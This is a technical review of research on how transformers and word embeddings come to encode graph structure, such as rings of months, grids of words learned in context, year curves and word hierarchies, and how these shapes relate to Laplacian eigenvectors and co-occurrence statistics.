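Plots can also make a map look more global than it is. Noroozizadeh and colleagues give the example of a chain whose nodes have the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, 1, …) and so on. Each vector overlaps only with its neighbours' vectors, but a plot may still show the whole chain. The researchers therefore also compared every pair of nodes. In the transformer trained on a ring, the similarity between nodes fell gradually with distance around the ring, which a purely local arrangement would not produce.

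### Using the map, and damaging it

A map in the weights could still be a by-product that the network never uses. The best evidence of use comes from Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*. They trained transformers to find paths between nodes of a graph with one-way links, then reduced the model to a single attention layer. This layer attended mainly to the goal and the current node, so they wrote a simple procedure to imitate it:

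1. Take the vectors that the attention layer computes for the goal and for the current node, and add them.
2. Move to the node whose own vector has the largest dot product with the sum.
3. Repeat from the new node.

On 500 pairs of nodes not used in training, the procedure was 99.8% accurate and the trained model 99.6%. In a larger test, the two produced identical paths more than 75% of the time. The dot product between the vectors of the goal and a candidate node fell with the distance between them, which explains why the model tended to choose short paths. The network therefore uses its vectors to find paths. But Khona and colleagues trained it on whole paths, so their result does not show that training on single links would be enough to produce vectors usable for this. They also did not compare the vectors with Laplacian eigenvectors.

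If many facts share one map, changing one fact should disturb the others. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, tested this with 2,048 entities arranged in three independent rings. A two-layer transformer learned which entity lies one to four steps away in each direction, and a plot of its internal vectors showed a ring. The researchers then used ROME, which edits the weights to change one stored fact. Accuracy on facts that should not have changed fell by about 2 percentage points when the new answer was one step from the correct one, by 67 points when it was two steps away, and by about 75 points when it was three or four steps away.

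The ring broke up as accuracy fell. Nishi and colleagues measured the damage by the total change in the distances between entities, relative to the original distances, which rose from 1.8 for one-step edits to about 28 for four-step edits. This measure would also rise if the ring expanded without changing shape. The plots do show broken rings, but the plotting method uses the model's answers to decide which entities are neighbours, so wrong answers alone can distort the plots. In Llama 3 8B, edits that moved months further from their correct place deformed the ring of months more and lowered scores on a general reasoning test.

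### Facts without a smooth graph

Some facts have no underlying ring or path. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied subjects that each have several relations, such as a birthplace and an occupation, with answers assigned at random. They prove that if the network can learn the subjects' vectors, a dimension proportional to R log N is enough for N subjects and R relations. Each subject's vector combines the vectors of its answers, and a small feed-forward layer selects the one for the requested relation.

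Trained networks behaved much as the theory predicts. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, networks with learned vectors needed 128 dimensions to memorize all the facts, while those with frozen random vectors needed 512. Ravfogel and colleagues also froze a trained network and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded a new set of random facts. The network answered many questions about these facts without further training, so its feed-forward layer had learned to select answers, not store them. When networks with learned vectors had too few dimensions, 84% of their errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 39% for networks with frozen vectors at similar accuracy.

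This complicates the case against capacity as an explanation. Noroozizadeh and colleagues showed that a table fits in their networks, but learned vectors need far fewer dimensions when each subject has many relations. The total number of parameters is similar, because the vectors store the facts that the layers would otherwise store.

This geometry also differs from a spectral embedding. A graph of 16 random relations has no slow eigenvectors apart from the constant one, because the next largest μ is only about 0.35. Each subject's vector describes its immediate neighbours but not the overall structure of the graph. A network can therefore have highly structured vectors, and rely on them to answer questions, without those vectors following the Laplacian's slow eigenvectors.

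## Graphs presented in a prompt

A language model can also learn a graph from walks on it in a prompt, without any change to the model's weights. Park and colleagues introduced the standard version of this task, which resembles the experiments in which people see unrelated pictures in an order set by a walk on a graph.

### Walks over unrelated words

Park and colleagues placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4×4 grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk over the words, without showing it the grid. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model assigns to the current word's neighbours. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score 19% on average. They also used a hexagonal lattice of 30 words and a ring of 10, for which the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours.

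At each layer, they averaged each word's vectors over the last 50 words of the prompt and applied PCA. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as their meanings would suggest. By layer 26 of 32, they were on opposite sides of the ring, as in the prompt's graph.

As the prompt grew longer, the Dirichlet energy fell to a minimum, and accuracy began to climb steeply soon afterwards. Park and colleagues infer that the model learns the graph before it can predict valid steps, and they hypothesize that it implicitly minimizes the energy. To test whether the model was simply copying, they calculated how accuracy would rise if it needed to see a word only once or twice before naming a valid neighbour. On a 50-word ring and a 25-word grid, measured accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, unlike either calculation. This rules out instant copying, but not copying that becomes reliable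 only after several repetitions.

Their theorem linking minimum energy to the PCA plot follows from splitting the energy into parts. If the matrix H of word vectors has singular values σ₁, σ₂, … and matching unit patterns u₁, u₂, … over the words, its energy is

σ₁² E(u₁) + σ₂² E(u₂) + …

where E(u) is the energy of a single pattern. The theorem requires each σₖ to be at least εₖ, for fixed minimums ε₁ > ε₂ > ε₃ > … > 0. The sum is lowest when every σₖ equals its minimum and the largest minimum goes to the smoothest pattern. So ε₁ goes to the constant vector, which centring removes, ε₂ to the Fiedler vector v₂ and ε₃ to v₃.

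The theorem assumes that the representation minimizes the energy and does not show that a language model minimizes it. Falling energy is weak evidence for an optimizer, because the energy also falls if each word's vector moves towards the average of its neighbours' vectors.

### Weekdays in a new order

When the words in a graph have related meanings, the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days of the week in a new ring that linked non-neighbouring days. The model first predicted days in calendar order, then switched to the new order as the prompt grew. At layer 21, however, the calendar circle still occupied the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth, the only two in which the energy fell.

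The clean separation may be partly due to the choice of ring. If the new order takes every second or every third day, the calendar circle and the new circle are different harmonics of the same ring, so their planes are exactly perpendicular. With a less regular order, the planes would overlap, and PCA could mix them.

The model can therefore follow the new order while most of the variation in its vectors still follows the old one. David and Fomin found a more complete change in Gemma-31B. When their prompt stated the new order as a rule, the distances between the days no longer followed the calendar at all.

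### Averaging over neighbours at every layer

Yang and colleagues propose a mechanism that needs no optimizer. An attention head adds to each position a weighted average of information from earlier positions. They sort these attention weights into four types, according to what is at the earlier position:

- the same word
- one of its neighbours in the graph
- any word at all
- the first token of the prompt, which attracts attention whatever it is.

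They prove that in a long prompt, all occurrences of word i approach a single vector zᵢ at each layer. Attention then changes this vector to

a zᵢ + b × (average of the neighbours' vectors) + c

where a and b are the weights on the same word and on its neighbours. The last two types of attention contribute only to c, which is the same for every word, so centring removes it. If the averaging matrix has an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, each layer multiplies that component by a + bμ. After T layers with the same weights, the spectral filter for the variance is (a + bμ)²ᵀ.

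When a is large enough compared with b, this filter favours the slow eigenvectors. If a were zero, a grid would also keep a checkerboard pattern, which has μ = −1. Real transformers add each layer's output to its input, which replaces a with 1 + a. This suppresses the checkerboard but, as Yang and colleagues note, also slows convergence.

Their main theorem is that the faster components vanish relative to the slow ones as first the prompt length and then the network depth goes to infinity, provided that the network's other operations do not amplify the fast components enough to cancel the effect. The weekday result shows that a real model can be far from this limit. If the new order takes every second or third day, the calendar circle is one of the faster pairs on the new ring, with μ = −0.22 or −0.90. It should fade first, yet it was still the largest component at layer 21.

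Yang and colleagues checked their assumption about attention by measuring how much of it goes to the same word, to neighbours or to the first token. They left out the "any word" type because it covers every position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the three types they measured received more than 72% of attention in total. This figure is hard to interpret because attention to the first token does no averaging, and because even a head that spread its attention evenly over a walk on a 4×4 grid would give about 28% to the same word and its neighbours.

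### Compressed edges and noisy walks

The theory also suggests why the model's grid is narrower at its edges. If attention covers all earlier occurrences of a word's neighbours, common neighbours get more weight than rare ones. Central words appear more often in a random walk, so the links between them become heavier.

Yang and colleagues' plotted prediction does have compressed edges, but it shows the eigenvectors of a symmetric normalized matrix. Their theorem implies that each word's entries in these eigenvectors must be divided by the square root of its degree to give its coordinates. This correction changes the predicted layout of the 4×4 grid. The table compares the gaps between columns along a middle row.

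| Matrix | Outer gap as a share of the middle gap |
|---|---|
| Laplacian L | 71% |
| Random-walk matrix P | 62% |
| P with links reweighted by word frequency | 73% |

Reweighting by frequency slightly reduces the compression, because the heavier central links bring the central words closer together. The unweighted P, which compresses the edges most, applies if a head attends only to the previous word, because each neighbour of a word is equally likely to precede it.

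Yang and colleagues then tested a prediction about noise by giving the walk a 1% chance of jumping to a random word at each step. The rate of invalid steps stayed constant in the prompt, but the model's own predictions contained none once the prompt was long enough. They take this as evidence that the model suppresses fast components. A model that counted which words follow each word and chose the most frequent would also ignore these rare jumps, so the test does not distinguish their theory from copying.

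### Copying as a rival explanation

In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) argues that copying explains both the accuracy and the geometry. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about each word into the next position. An induction head uses that information to find what followed the current word earlier in the prompt. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears, which is always a valid step on a random walk.

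Arditi identified both kinds of head by their attention on repeated random sequences, then set the outputs of selected heads to zero while Llama-3.1-8B processed walks on the 4×4 grid.

| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 0.60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
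| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 |

The grid disappeared from the PCA plot without the 32 previous-token heads but stayed visible without the 32 induction heads, so the model can represent the grid and still predict badly.

Arditi attributes the map to neighbour mixing. The word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours, so a previous-token head mixes a neighbour's vector into the vector for "apple". Averaging over many occurrences gives roughly the vector for "apple" plus the average of its neighbours' vectors. Consistent with this, when "math" follows "plane", its vector tends to lie between the average vectors for the two words.

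### The filter of neighbour mixing

One round of this mixing makes the graph visible even in random vectors, and on a ring we can calculate its effect. If the rows of E are the random starting vectors, mixing produces (I + P)E. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so EEᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The inner products after mixing are therefore approximately proportional to (I + P)², and the spectral filter is (1 + μ)².

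On a ring of ten nodes, four pairs of eigenvectors have μ = 0.809, 0.309, −0.309 and −0.809, and the alternating eigenvector has μ = −1. After one round, their filter values are 3.27, 1.71, 0.48, 0.04 and 0, respectively. The first pair then accounts for 2 × 3.27 out of a total of 11, or about 60% of the variance.

When a = b, Yang and colleagues' filter is the same up to a constant factor, but they apply it once per layer. The two accounts therefore differ mainly in the number of rounds.

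| Rounds of mixing | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 60% | 31% |
| 2 | 77% | 21% |
| 4 | 93% | 7% |

Park and colleagues' ring prompts should give a weaker circle because they list separate pairs. If nothing comes between the pairs, half of the preceding words belong to an unrelated pair. This halves the neighbour term, and one round then gives the first pair only 44%.

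Arditi notes that the explanation is limited because a real head transforms the vector before adding it and a single head cannot pass on the whole vector. This could change the shape completely. If the head wrote the neighbour's vector at full strength into directions unrelated to the original ones, the filter would be 1 + μ², which is largest for the alternating eigenvector, and the first two components would not show a ring. So neighbour mixing explains the ring only if the heads keep enough of the neighbour's vector in its original directions.

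Previous-token heads also don't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, since they work from the start of the prompt. Averaging over more words can't explain the delay, because Park and colleagues always averaged over the last 50. Arditi suggests that Yang and colleagues' theory, which describes how the vectors change across both context and layers, may give a more complete explanation. The experiments also cover only the 4×4 grid, where copying is enough to solve the task.

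### Removing and transplanting the geometry

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested whether the map is only a by-product by removing the three directions that best captured the grid across ten walks with the same word placement. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Removing both the grid directions and the two strongest previous-token heads lowered accuracy more than removing either alone. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads contribute to the task.

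The random directions are a weak control because they contain almost none of the differences between the words' vectors, while the grid directions contain much of them. Removing the grid directions could therefore make it harder for the model to identify the word it has just read, whether or not it uses the words' arrangement as a map.

To look for evidence of more than copying, Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed two graphs in one prompt, alternating segments of walks on a grid and on a ring that used the same 16 words. They report that when the prompt contained equal amounts of each, both graphs appeared in perpendicular subspaces, whereas they would expect copying to produce a single blend. But principal components are always perpendicular, so perpendicularity alone is not evidence of two separate maps. A stronger test would compare the plots with what neighbour mixing would produce on the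 combined graph.

They also found that the model needed more context to follow the grid than the ring, and attributed this to the grid's longer description (96 bits compared with 64). They compared only two graphs, so any other difference between the grid and the ring could explain the result equally well.

Their interventions test causes more directly. They took 200 pairs of prompts that ended in the same word, one prompt from each graph, and copied the final vector from one prompt into the other. A score of 0 means the model still favours neighbours from the receiving prompt's graph, and 1 means its preference switches fully to the other graph. The score was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30. The layer 30 score is unsurprising, because a vector so close to the output already contains most of the prediction. The layer 16 score is more informative, but the copied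 vector could still contain a list of likely next words instead of a map of the graph.

In a second intervention, Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average final vector for ring prompts from the average for grid prompts and added five times the difference to new ring prompts. This recovered 0.449 of the contrast between the two graphs, compared with 0.019 for a random vector of the same length and −0.006 for a vector calculated from shuffled labels. This is good evidence that the model represents which graph it is reading about. But the experiment does not test whether the model represents the graph's coordinates, because adding the same vector to every word leaves the words' arrangement unchanged. They conclude that the model uses copying together with a representation of the overall structure.

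### Using the map for another task

If a model has a map of the graph, the map should be useful for more than predicting the next step of the walk that created it. Lepori and colleagues tested this in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. When the answer came directly after the walk, the models usually named a valid neighbour. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, although the geometry was at least as clear. Copying could explain this difference, since an induction head predicts what followed the current token earlier in the prompt, and in the second case the current token is a formatting token instead of a word from the walk.

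Lepori and colleagues then added examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and asked for the partner of a new word. On the 4×4 grid, the models were right about 40% of the time for both one-step and two-step rules. Picking an observed neighbour at random would score 33% on the one-step rule. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues, who call the representations "largely inert", also found that the words' vectors followed the grid less closely in the examples than in the walk.

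Reasoning models that write out intermediate steps did better on lines, but the accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates.

In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues found that suitable demonstrations can make models use such maps more. Before the test question, they showed the model up to 32 demonstrations, each with its own walk, rule examples and answer. Every demonstration assigned the words to the graph differently, so the model could not copy the answer. Accuracy on a two-step rule rose for all three Qwen3 models on all five graphs tested, and demonstrations from a different kind of graph also helped.

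The map moved to different directions in the model's vector space but became no clearer. The energy of the vectors in the test walk and a linear probe's ability to recover the links barely changed. Probes trained without demonstrations no longer worked well, which is better evidence that the map moved than the result Matsutani and colleagues stress, that the average shift was nearly perpendicular to the map. That result means little by itself, because a random direction in a space of 2,560 dimensions makes an angle of about 88° with any given plane.

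They then erased the directions that encoded the graph. Compared with erasing equally many random directions of the same size, this reduced the probability of the correct answer more when the prompt contained demonstrations than when it did not. The map therefore seems to matter more after demonstrations, but they caution that shortcuts such as eliminating unlikely answers also contribute to the improvement. Accuracy changed while the energy did not, so measuring the energy cannot establish whether a model uses its map.

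### Successor features in Llama

A successor representation would also produce a map with the graph's slow eigenvectors. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for one in Llama 3 70B. They gave the model 401-step walks on the graph from the human experiments, which has three communities of five nodes. Two-dimensional maps of the model's vectors looked more like a map of the successor matrix M in later layers than in earlier ones.

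To look for individual features, they trained sparse autoencoders, which express each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.62 with M and 0.49 with the transition matrix P. A second feature had a correlation of 0.60 with the error signal of temporal-difference learning. Each word has four equally likely successors, so the best possible next-word accuracy is 25%. Switching off the second feature in layer 64 of 80 lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% and distorted the communities in the following layer.

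The comparison with P may favour M because M counts the current visit, whereas P gives the current word a probability of zero. On this graph, a feature that responded only to one word and carried no information about the links would correlate at about 0.70 with that word's column of M (for γ = 0.9) and at −0.16 with its column of P. The error signal also includes the current word. A comparison that controlled for word identity would be more convincing. Demircan and colleagues ask whether induction heads could give rise to these representations.

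### Telling the mechanisms apart

A ring or grid in a PCA plot does not distinguish between energy minimization, repeated averaging, one round of mixing and a successor representation, because all four keep the eigenvectors that vary slowly across the graph.

The sizes of the components are more informative. The energy of Kowalyshyn and colleagues' ring was far above the value for Yang and colleagues' limit of infinite depth. It was close to the energy of random vectors after a quarter of the average of its neighbours is added to each vector. This favours weak mixing between neighbours over strong smoothing at every layer, although other variation in the vectors could also raise the energy.

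A clearer test of previous-token mixing would put unrelated words between the two members of every link, so that the word before each node was no longer its neighbour. If a map still formed, the model would need attention over longer distances to build it. David and Fomin's results already hint at this, because they found rings in vectors measured just before the model answered a question, not during a walk. Researchers could test whether the model uses the map by repeating Park and colleagues' experiment of moving a word to a new position, but with a task the model cannot solve by copying.

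## Months, years, places and word hierarchies in trained language models

If the concepts in a trained language model follow the eigenvectors of a graph, the graph's edge weights have to come from the statistics of the text, because ordinary text doesn't list the links between months or between years. The simplest candidate for these weights is how often two words occur near each other.

### Circles, maps and rippled curves

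In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped similar features from sparse autoencoders and tested whether each group was two-dimensional or only a combination of simpler parts. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. The items in each of these groups lay in order around a circle, usually in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly the concept was present. Years don't repeat in a cycle, but a strongly bent chain can look like a circle.

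Engels and colleagues then gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Weekday questions correct (of 49) | Month questions correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has both circles and still fails, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them. For the other two models, the researchers found the plane of the circle at the word "Monday", moved the vector to another day's position in that plane, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this redirected the answer almost as well as replacing the whole vector. The position on the circle is therefore enough to determine which day the model starts from. The model could then find the answer using base-10 number features rather than by adding angles.

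Karkada and colleagues cite two other observations. Gurnee and Tegmark showed in 2024 that a linear probe can read the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of events, from a language model's vectors. In 2025, Gurnee and other colleagues studied how a model counts when deciding where to break a line, and found that the counts lie along a curve with "ripples", meaning it keeps bending into further dimensions.

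### Co-occurrence that depends only on distance

To explain all of these shapes, Karkada and colleagues start from M*, the normalized co-occurrence matrix whose leading eigenvectors word2vec learns. They assume that within a family such as the months, the entry for two words depends only on the distance between them in time or space, through a function called the kernel. In Wikipedia, the kernel for months and for years is roughly exponential, so it falls by a roughly constant factor ρ with each step. In the case of years, they first had to add a constant, because years far apart have negative entries, but centring removes it.

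M* is already close to the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio, so the matrix to analyse for year words is ρ^|i−j| itself. The exact 1/λ filter does not apply, because it comes from taking the logarithm of that matrix.

On a ring, every kernel keeps the sines and cosines as eigenvectors and changes only the filter. For the months, Karkada and colleagues add up the exponential over all the ways round the year, since April follows January but also precedes the next one. In terms of the ring's Laplacian eigenvalues, their result is the spectral filter

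(1 − ρ²) / ((1 − ρ)² + ρλ)

This has the same form as the filters for features that vary smoothly over a graph and for the successor representation. It always falls as λ grows, but not steeply. If the embedding keeps every component, the circle of months holds 43% of the variance when ρ = 0.5, and no more than 63% however close ρ is to 1. The next pair of components holds 22% when ρ = 0.5 and 17% as ρ approaches 1. Adding one of this pair as a third axis raises the circle twice a year and lowers it twice, which bends it into the saddle in Karkada and colleagues' plots.

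Another kernel could rank the same eigenvectors differently. If each month occurred most often with the month half a year away, the leading components would place January and July together.

### A chain with altered ends

A chain is less simple. Let K be the matrix with entries ρ^|i−j|, and let E be a diagonal matrix with 1 for each of the two end nodes and 0 elsewhere. Then

K⁻¹ = [ρL + (1 − ρ)²I + ρ(1 − ρ)E] / (1 − ρ²)

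We can check this on three nodes with ρ = ½. K and the matrix in square brackets are

```
1  ½  ¼          1   −½    0
½  1  ½         −½   5/4  −½
¼  ½  1          0   −½    1
```

Multiplying the first row of K by the three columns of the second matrix gives ¾, 0 and 0. The other rows work the same way, so the product is ¾ times the identity matrix, and ¾ is 1 − ρ².

Inverting a matrix or adding a multiple of I leaves its eigenvectors unchanged, so K has the same eigenvectors as L + (1 − ρ)E. This is the Laplacian of a chain whose end nodes each have an extra link of weight 1 − ρ to a point fixed at zero. The extra links pull the eigenvectors' end values towards zero. When ρ is close to 1, they have little effect, so the chain's cosines are a good approximation.

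For three nodes with ρ = ½, the constant vector (1, 1, 1) becomes (1, 1.19, 1). Centring then restores the chain's other two eigenvectors exactly, because the symmetry of three nodes leaves no alternative. Four decades are enough to show a lasting difference:

| Matrix | First component after centring | Outer gap as a share of the middle gap |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian L | 1, 0.41, −0.41, −1 | 71% |
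| K with ρ = 0.9 | 1, 0.43, −0.43, −1 | 66% |
| K with ρ = 0.5 | 1, 0.50, −0.50, −1 | 50% |

The eigenvectors in Karkada and colleagues' theory are thus exactly the Laplacian's for months and approximately the Laplacian's for years. Karkada and colleagues solve the chain of years in the limit of many closely spaced points, where the altered ends produce waves that do not fit a whole number of half-cycles into the timeline.

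### Years, dates and the 48 states

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on years by estimating ρ from the co-occurrence counts and using it to predict the whole curve from 1700 to 2020. They compared the prediction with word embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Plotting any two components against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by two oscillations at right angles. The word embeddings of years follow such curves, as do those of the 365 dates of the year. The theory gets the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves about right, but usually not their absolute size. One reason is that M* has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, while the simple version of the theory assumes it has no negative ones.

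Some of the departures have clear causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss the wars that those years don't follow the same pattern as other years. Gemma's tokenizer splits each year into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors even though they are far apart in time.

For places, Karkada and colleagues used the 48 contiguous US states and a kernel that falls exponentially with the distance between the states' centres. Because the states are irregularly spaced, they calculated the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, as they do in word embeddings, in the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma and in Gemma 2 2B. The match is loose. They chose the decay rate by eye and judged the agreement from coloured maps. They also left out Gemma's first component, which separates states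 with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

Slow waves also explain why linear probes can read out dates and coordinates, since a probe only has to add waves together to approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that, on a ring or a grid that wraps round, the probe's squared error falls at least as fast as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components and D the dimension of the underlying space. On a long chain, the first cosine alone accounts for 98.6% of the variance in position. An accurate probe is therefore good evidence for one slow component but little evidence for the others.

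### The circle without links between months

Karkada and colleagues deleted the direct links between months, but the months still formed a circle because other seasonal words link them indirectly. The researchers set every month–month entry of M* to zero, the value for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, so a graph of the twelve months alone would have had no edges.

As a small example, suppose that M* contains the months and N other words, all spread evenly round the year, and that each entry is the cosine of the angle between two words' positions in the year. Deleting the month–month entries leaves two large positive eigenvalues and adds two small negative ones. If a model reproduced every entry, the negative pair would exactly cancel the circle of months. An embedding that keeps only the two largest eigenvalues leaves out the negative pair, so it recovers most of the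 circle.

| Other seasonal words (N) | Share of the original circle's variance |
|---|---|
| 12 | 45% |
| 120 | 85% |
| 1,200 | 98% |

Karkada and colleagues use the Davis–Kahan theorem to make the general argument. The large eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion always affects only 144 entries. When they tried the reconstruction with small vocabularies, the months and ten strongly seasonal words gave a circle in the right order, but the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

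The relevant graph is therefore the graph of the whole vocabulary, and the months are only twelve of its nodes. The theory is also harder to test by editing the training text, because an editor would have to remove the seasonal associations of thousands of words.

### Broad categories before narrow ones

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the same reasoning to hypernyms, words for more general categories ("bird" is a hypernym of "owl"). Their graph comes from WordNet, a dictionary database that records these relations. They find that M* falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between two words, and assume it depends on nothing else.

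For a balanced binary tree, they prove that every eigenvector of M* is one of two kinds. Some depend only on a word's level in the tree. The others each belong to one split in the tree, with opposite signs on its two sides and zero everywhere else. If the kernel is positive and always falls with distance, the largest eigenvalue belongs to an eigenvector of the first kind, with the same sign throughout. Higher splits have larger leading eigenvalues than lower ones, because a higher split covers the same levels plus at least one more, and adding a level to this kind of matrix cannot reduce its largest eigenvalue. In the tree of seven animals used earlier, with the decay that Nava and Wyart fitted to words for organisms (ρ = 0.29), the eigenvalue for mammals versus birds is 1.5 times the one for "dog" versus "cat".

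The chain's identity extends to trees. If K has entries ρ^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of links between two nodes, then

K⁻¹ = [I − ρA + ρ²(D − I)] / (1 − ρ²)

This follows from multiplying row i of the bracket by column j of K. When j ≠ i, one neighbour of i is a step closer to j and the other dᵢ − 1 are a step further away, so the product is ρ^ℓ − ρ(ρ^(ℓ−1) + (dᵢ − 1)ρ^(ℓ+1)) + ρ²(dᵢ − 1)ρ^ℓ = 0. When j = i, the product is 1 − ρ².

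Since A = D − L, the eigenvectors of K are those of L − (1 − ρ)D. The second term favours large values at nodes with many links, which in a hierarchy are the general words. On the first split, the Laplacian and the co-occurrence kernel separate the same branches, but the Laplacian places the specific word further out ("dog" at 1, "mammal" at 0.73), while the kernel places the general word further out ("mammal" at 1, "dog" at 0.87). Trained embeddings could therefore be used to distinguish the two predictions.

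Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each of many root words. They compared whole subspaces because splits at the same level have equal eigenvalues. In word embeddings and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, the overlap with the theory was well above that for shuffled words. This supports the order of the splits, but only for words with a single WordNet meaning among the candidates and for trees that branch evenly. Shuffling is a weak control, because any embedding that puts related words together would have a higher overlap than shuffled words.

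Kiho Park and colleagues proposed that language models keep the difference between "bird" and "animal" perpendicular to "animal" so that the model can change one without disturbing the other. But vectors calculated from the co-occurrence kernel alone have nearly the same right angles, so the angles are not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies.

### Distance along the curve

If the curve bends, the straight-line distance between two years is a poor measure of the time between them. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proves that distance along the curve can be a good measure. Suppose the vectors have length one and, for nearby concepts, the cosine between them is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance s² between the concepts. The squared distance between two vectors is 2 − 2g(s²), which is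 close to −2g′(0)s² when s is small. Each short step along the curve is therefore about √(−2g′(0)) times the matching step between concepts. Adding up these steps shows that the length of any path along the curve is the same multiple of the length of the matching path between concepts.

Modell and colleagues tested this by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest paths between points. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, path length correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. The years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 were in almost perfect order along their curve, but their spacing did not match the calendar. A logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), fitted far better, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, 1989 and 1999 are 4.6 times as far apart as 1900 and 1910. They chose 2019 because GPT-2 came out that year, but they turned to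 the logarithm only after the even scale had failed. A kernel that depends only on the number of years between two dates cannot produce this stretching, but a chain with weaker links between recent years could.

The two theories also conflict at short distances. With an exponential kernel, the squared distance between neighbouring vectors is proportional to s, not s². Sampling such a timeline every month instead of every year would make the measured curve about 3.5 times as long, and its length would grow without limit as the sampling became finer. The conflict disappears if the embedding keeps only the slow waves, because a sum of a few waves is a smooth curve. This fits the fact that Modell and colleagues usually had to project the vectors onto a few components before the distances matched.

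### Circles that disappear and maps that need no co-occurrence

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that the circle of months also depends on how many hidden dimensions a network has. They trained autoencoders to compress and then restore lists of which of 10,000 words occur in a Wikipedia passage. With 1,000 hidden dimensions, the months formed a circle. In this arrangement, "December" helps the network restore "Christmas", and the contributions of all twelve months to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

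In a simpler test with 12 artificial features on a ring, a nonlinear autoencoder with fewer than six dimensions arranged them in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, it placed features in opposite pairs and used its nonlinearity to remove the interference. With 12, it gave every feature its own direction. In the text data, the months became nearly perpendicular at a size where the Roman numerals still lay in order. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, favours the shared arrangement because projecting d features onto m dimensions needs a total squared weight of only m, instead of about d.

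This limits what co-occurrence can predict. Extra dimensions in word2vec add finer waves and leave the circle in place, but in these autoencoders they eventually remove it. A concept may therefore lack the predicted shape because the network has enough dimensions to store its members separately.

Prieto and colleagues found that a network can also learn a map from inputs with no correlations to exploit. They trained a small network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, using 1,000 cities and no repeated pairs. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the embedding directions that encode the map lowered the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing them lowered it to 22.4%. The network formed the map because the task required coordinates. A language model's map of states could come from text statistics or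 from a task like this one. Word embeddings are trained without such a task, so text statistics must be enough to produce their maps.

### From word vectors to deep layers

Word embeddings give each word one fixed vector, so they can't separate the month "May" from the verb. Because of the verb, the co-occurrences of "May" differ from those of the other months, and its embedding lies away from their circle. Karkada and colleagues exclude it when they compute the components. In Gemma 2 2B, "May" on its own stays out of place through every layer. After the words "The month of the year is", it starts out of place but moves closer to the circle in later layers. The theory predicts the circle but doesn't explain how context identifies "May" as a month.

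Context can also move the circle as a whole. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examines the weekday's vector in Llama-3.1-8B for nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. The vectors for any one day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. The researchers then put each of the seven days at the end of every excerpt and subtracted the average of that excerpt's seven vectors. The scatter fell to 0.23, so most of it came from shifts common to all the days. The days therefore keep their order in natural text, but a plot that mixes contexts without this correction can hide it.

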